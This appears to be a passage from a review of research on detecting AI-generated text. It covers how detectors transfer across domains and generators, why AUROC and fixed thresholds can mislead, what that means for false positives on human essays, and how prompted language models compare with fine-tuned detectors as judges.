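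In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) ran a more controlled experiment to investigate why detectors transfer better to some sources than to others. They used seven LLMs and six kinds of prompt to generate counterparts to human-written paper abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. They then fine-tuned a separate detector on each combination of model, prompt and type of text. Detectors were nearly perfect on texts like those they were trained on, but those trained on abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. Those trained on text by the Qwen or Solar models also did poorly on text by Llama.

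Xia and colleagues measured the difference between human and machine texts on each of 80 linguistic features, first in the training data and then in the test data. They subtracted the test difference from the training difference and correlated the result with accuracy. The strongest overall correlation was 0.42, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. It was for past-tense verbs, when DeBERTa detectors were trained on one LLM's text and tested on another's. When the type of text changed, the passive voice had a correlation of about 0.3, but no feature remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

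This method can only explain why accuracy falls more in one direction of transfer than in the other. A feature's shift from abstracts to news is the same size as its shift from news to abstracts but has the opposite sign, so if accuracy falls equally in both directions, the two cases cancel out. A feature could therefore cause large losses every time the type of text changes and still show no correlation with them.

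### New generators and another question-answering corpus

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested detectors on text from generators and a corpus that were not in their training data. They fine-tuned five BERT-type models on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Five other LLMs, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, wrote answers to questions from HC3 and from a second corpus, ELI5.

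On HC3, RoBERTa still detected text from unfamiliar generators well. Its AUROC ranged from 0.976 to 0.993, and the highest value, on text by Llama-3.1-8B, had a bootstrap interval of 0.987 to 0.997. On ELI5, DeBERTa's performance fell to chance on text by TinyLlama (AUROC 0.500, interval 0.441 to 0.560) and Llama-2-13B (AUROC 0.499, interval 0.436 to 0.561).

Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle. DeBERTa's failure only weakly supports this, because the two corpora are closely related. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which also supplied 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in HC3. ELECTRA, another of the five detectors, kept an AUROC of 0.910 to 0.968 on ELI5. DeBERTa reached 0.876 on a different ELI5 test set, in which Mistral-7B wrote the machine answers. Its failure may therefore depend on the particular trained model and on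 the combination of corpus and generator. The intervals account for the choice of test texts but not for variation between training runs.

Similarity between generators was a poor predictor of how well the detectors transferred. Contrary to their expectation, Baidya and colleagues found that the detectors tended to do better on models whose texts were further from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representation, though only one of the six correlations was significant.

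Pudasaini and colleagues tested their best classifier from each benchmark on text by three more recent generators, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The one trained on PAN missed 23.3% of the GPT-5.2 texts but less than 1% of the others. The one trained on COLING missed 18.4% of the Gemini texts and about 3.5% of the others. The test contained no human texts, so it cannot show whether a low miss rate comes from accurate detection or from flagging most texts as machine-written.

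David's thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compared fine-tuned detectors with Binoculars, which needs no labelled texts, on several generations of two companies' models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o4-mini and from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Sonnet. Binoculars measures how improbable a text is under one LLM, relative to how improbable a second LLM's predictions are under the first. It failed on the newer generators. Fine-tuned detectors still detected text from the models they were trained on, but a detector that transferred from one generation to another did not necessarily transfer in the opposite direction.

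Authorship is less clear when a person and a model write a text together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Binoculars and a trained detector, Pangram, each caught about 72% of fully machine-written texts in one benchmark. Pangram flagged 94% of jointly written texts, while Binoculars flagged 34%. For these texts, the better detector depends on whether the user wants to find any machine involvement or only texts that a machine wrote entirely.

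### When the old threshold fails

Suppose a university's detector gives each essay a score, and higher scores suggest machine writing. On the essays used to develop it, human texts average 30 and machine texts 70, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 53.3 wrongly flags 1% of human essays and catches 95% of machine ones, and the AUROC is 0.998.

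Students in another department write more formally, and scores there are 20 points higher for both human and machine-written essays. AUROC is still 0.998, because the essays rank in the same order. But human essays now average 50 points, and 37% of them are flagged at the old threshold. Among 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, the detector flags all 50 and about 352 of the human-written ones. Only one in eight flagged essays is machine-written, compared with about five in six before.

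Baidya and colleagues' results show the same pattern. When RoBERTa moved from HC3 to the ELI5 test set with Mistral's answers, its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974, but its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.7%. Machine texts had an average score above 0.999 both times, so nearly all the errors must have been human texts that RoBERTa labelled as machine-written. Since half of the texts are human, this implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 6% to about 41%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 85% for DeBERTa, which had an AUROC of 0.876 and an accuracy of 57.3%.

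Detectors with similar average accuracy can wrongly flag human texts in different domains. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes detectors that were trained on question answering and then kept at fixed thresholds. RoBERTa flagged none of the human texts from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, but 51.6% of those from Wikipedia. BERT flagged 41.5% of the human texts from arXiv and 9.9% of those from Wikipedia. Their balanced accuracy (the mean of the recall on human and on machine texts) was nearly equal, at 77.9% for RoBERTa and 79.6% for BERT. The best detector in the study, which added 30 linguistic features to DeBERTa, reached 85.9% but still flagged 18.7% of human texts.

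AUROC and other scores can diverge because of unequal class proportions as well as a misplaced threshold. When El Attar and colleagues tested their classifier on pairs in which both the domain and the model family were new, average AUROC was 0.951 and macro-F1 only 60.2. They attribute the contrast to scores shifting relative to the threshold. But the mean recall of the two classes was 80.8%, so unequal class proportions probably account for much of the low macro-F1. Even classifiers trained and tested on the same pair had a mean recall of 95.4% and a macro-F1 of only 78.7.

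AUROC can also mislead even when the source stays the same. If 2% of human texts score higher than every machine text and the other 98% score lower than every machine text, AUROC is 0.98, yet a threshold that flags at most 1% of human texts will catch no machine text. David found detectors with high AUROC that caught almost nothing at such low false-positive rates. He also warns that many tests include too few human texts to measure these rates. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 human texts would produce one false positive on average, and often none.

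If a detector still ranks texts well in a new domain, a developer can reset its threshold using only human texts from that domain. In the university example, a threshold of 73.3 would bring the false-positive rate back to 1% and still catch 95% of machine essays. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set its threshold to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, which are very unlikely to be machine-written. David also sets thresholds this way, using human collections that contain millions of documents. With additional training on difficult examples, it cut the false-positive rate from about 1% to 0.25% while catching 90% of machine texts. Changing the threshold does not help when the ranking is no better than chance, as with DeBERTa on the ELI5 texts where its AUROC was 0.5.

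### Language models as judges

An LLM can also be prompted to judge whether a text is machine-written, which avoids training on one corpus. Baidya and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate seven aspects of a text, such as formulaic language and personal voice, before giving a final score from 0 to 100. For Llama-2-13B, they compared the probabilities of a "yes" and a "no" answer. The examples in the prompts came from the same corpus as the test text. The table compares these prompted LLMs with detectors fine-tuned on the other corpus, with accuracy measured at a threshold halfway along the scale.

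| Detector | HC3: AUROC | HC3: accuracy | ELI5: AUROC | ELI5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.847 | 76.0% | 0.909 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 0.716 | 70.0% | 0.782 | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 0.812 | 71.5% | 0.810 | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, with examples | 0.668 | 63.5% | 0.637 | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the other corpus | 0.966 | 90.5% | 0.974 | 79.7% |
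| DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | 0.889 | 77.5% | 0.876 | 57.3% |

RoBERTa ranked the texts better than either LLM, even on a corpus it had not trained on. In accuracy, however, GPT-4o-mini was 8 points ahead of RoBERTa on ELI5, where RoBERTa's threshold had failed, and 14.5 points behind on HC3. Each LLM score comes from only 200 texts, so it has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points.

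The examples lowered AUROC for all five LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters, on both corpora. Baidya and colleagues took the examples from the same corpus as the test text and chose them for their similarity to it, so unfamiliar sources did not cause the drop. The prompt already stated the question these LLMs had to answer, whereas the classes had no names in Roussinov and colleagues' few-shot test of GPT-4o. When the question is already stated, a few examples may do more harm than good, because human and machine answers differ in many ways unrelated to authorship. All of these LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, and the comparison does not yet include the much stronger models of 2026.
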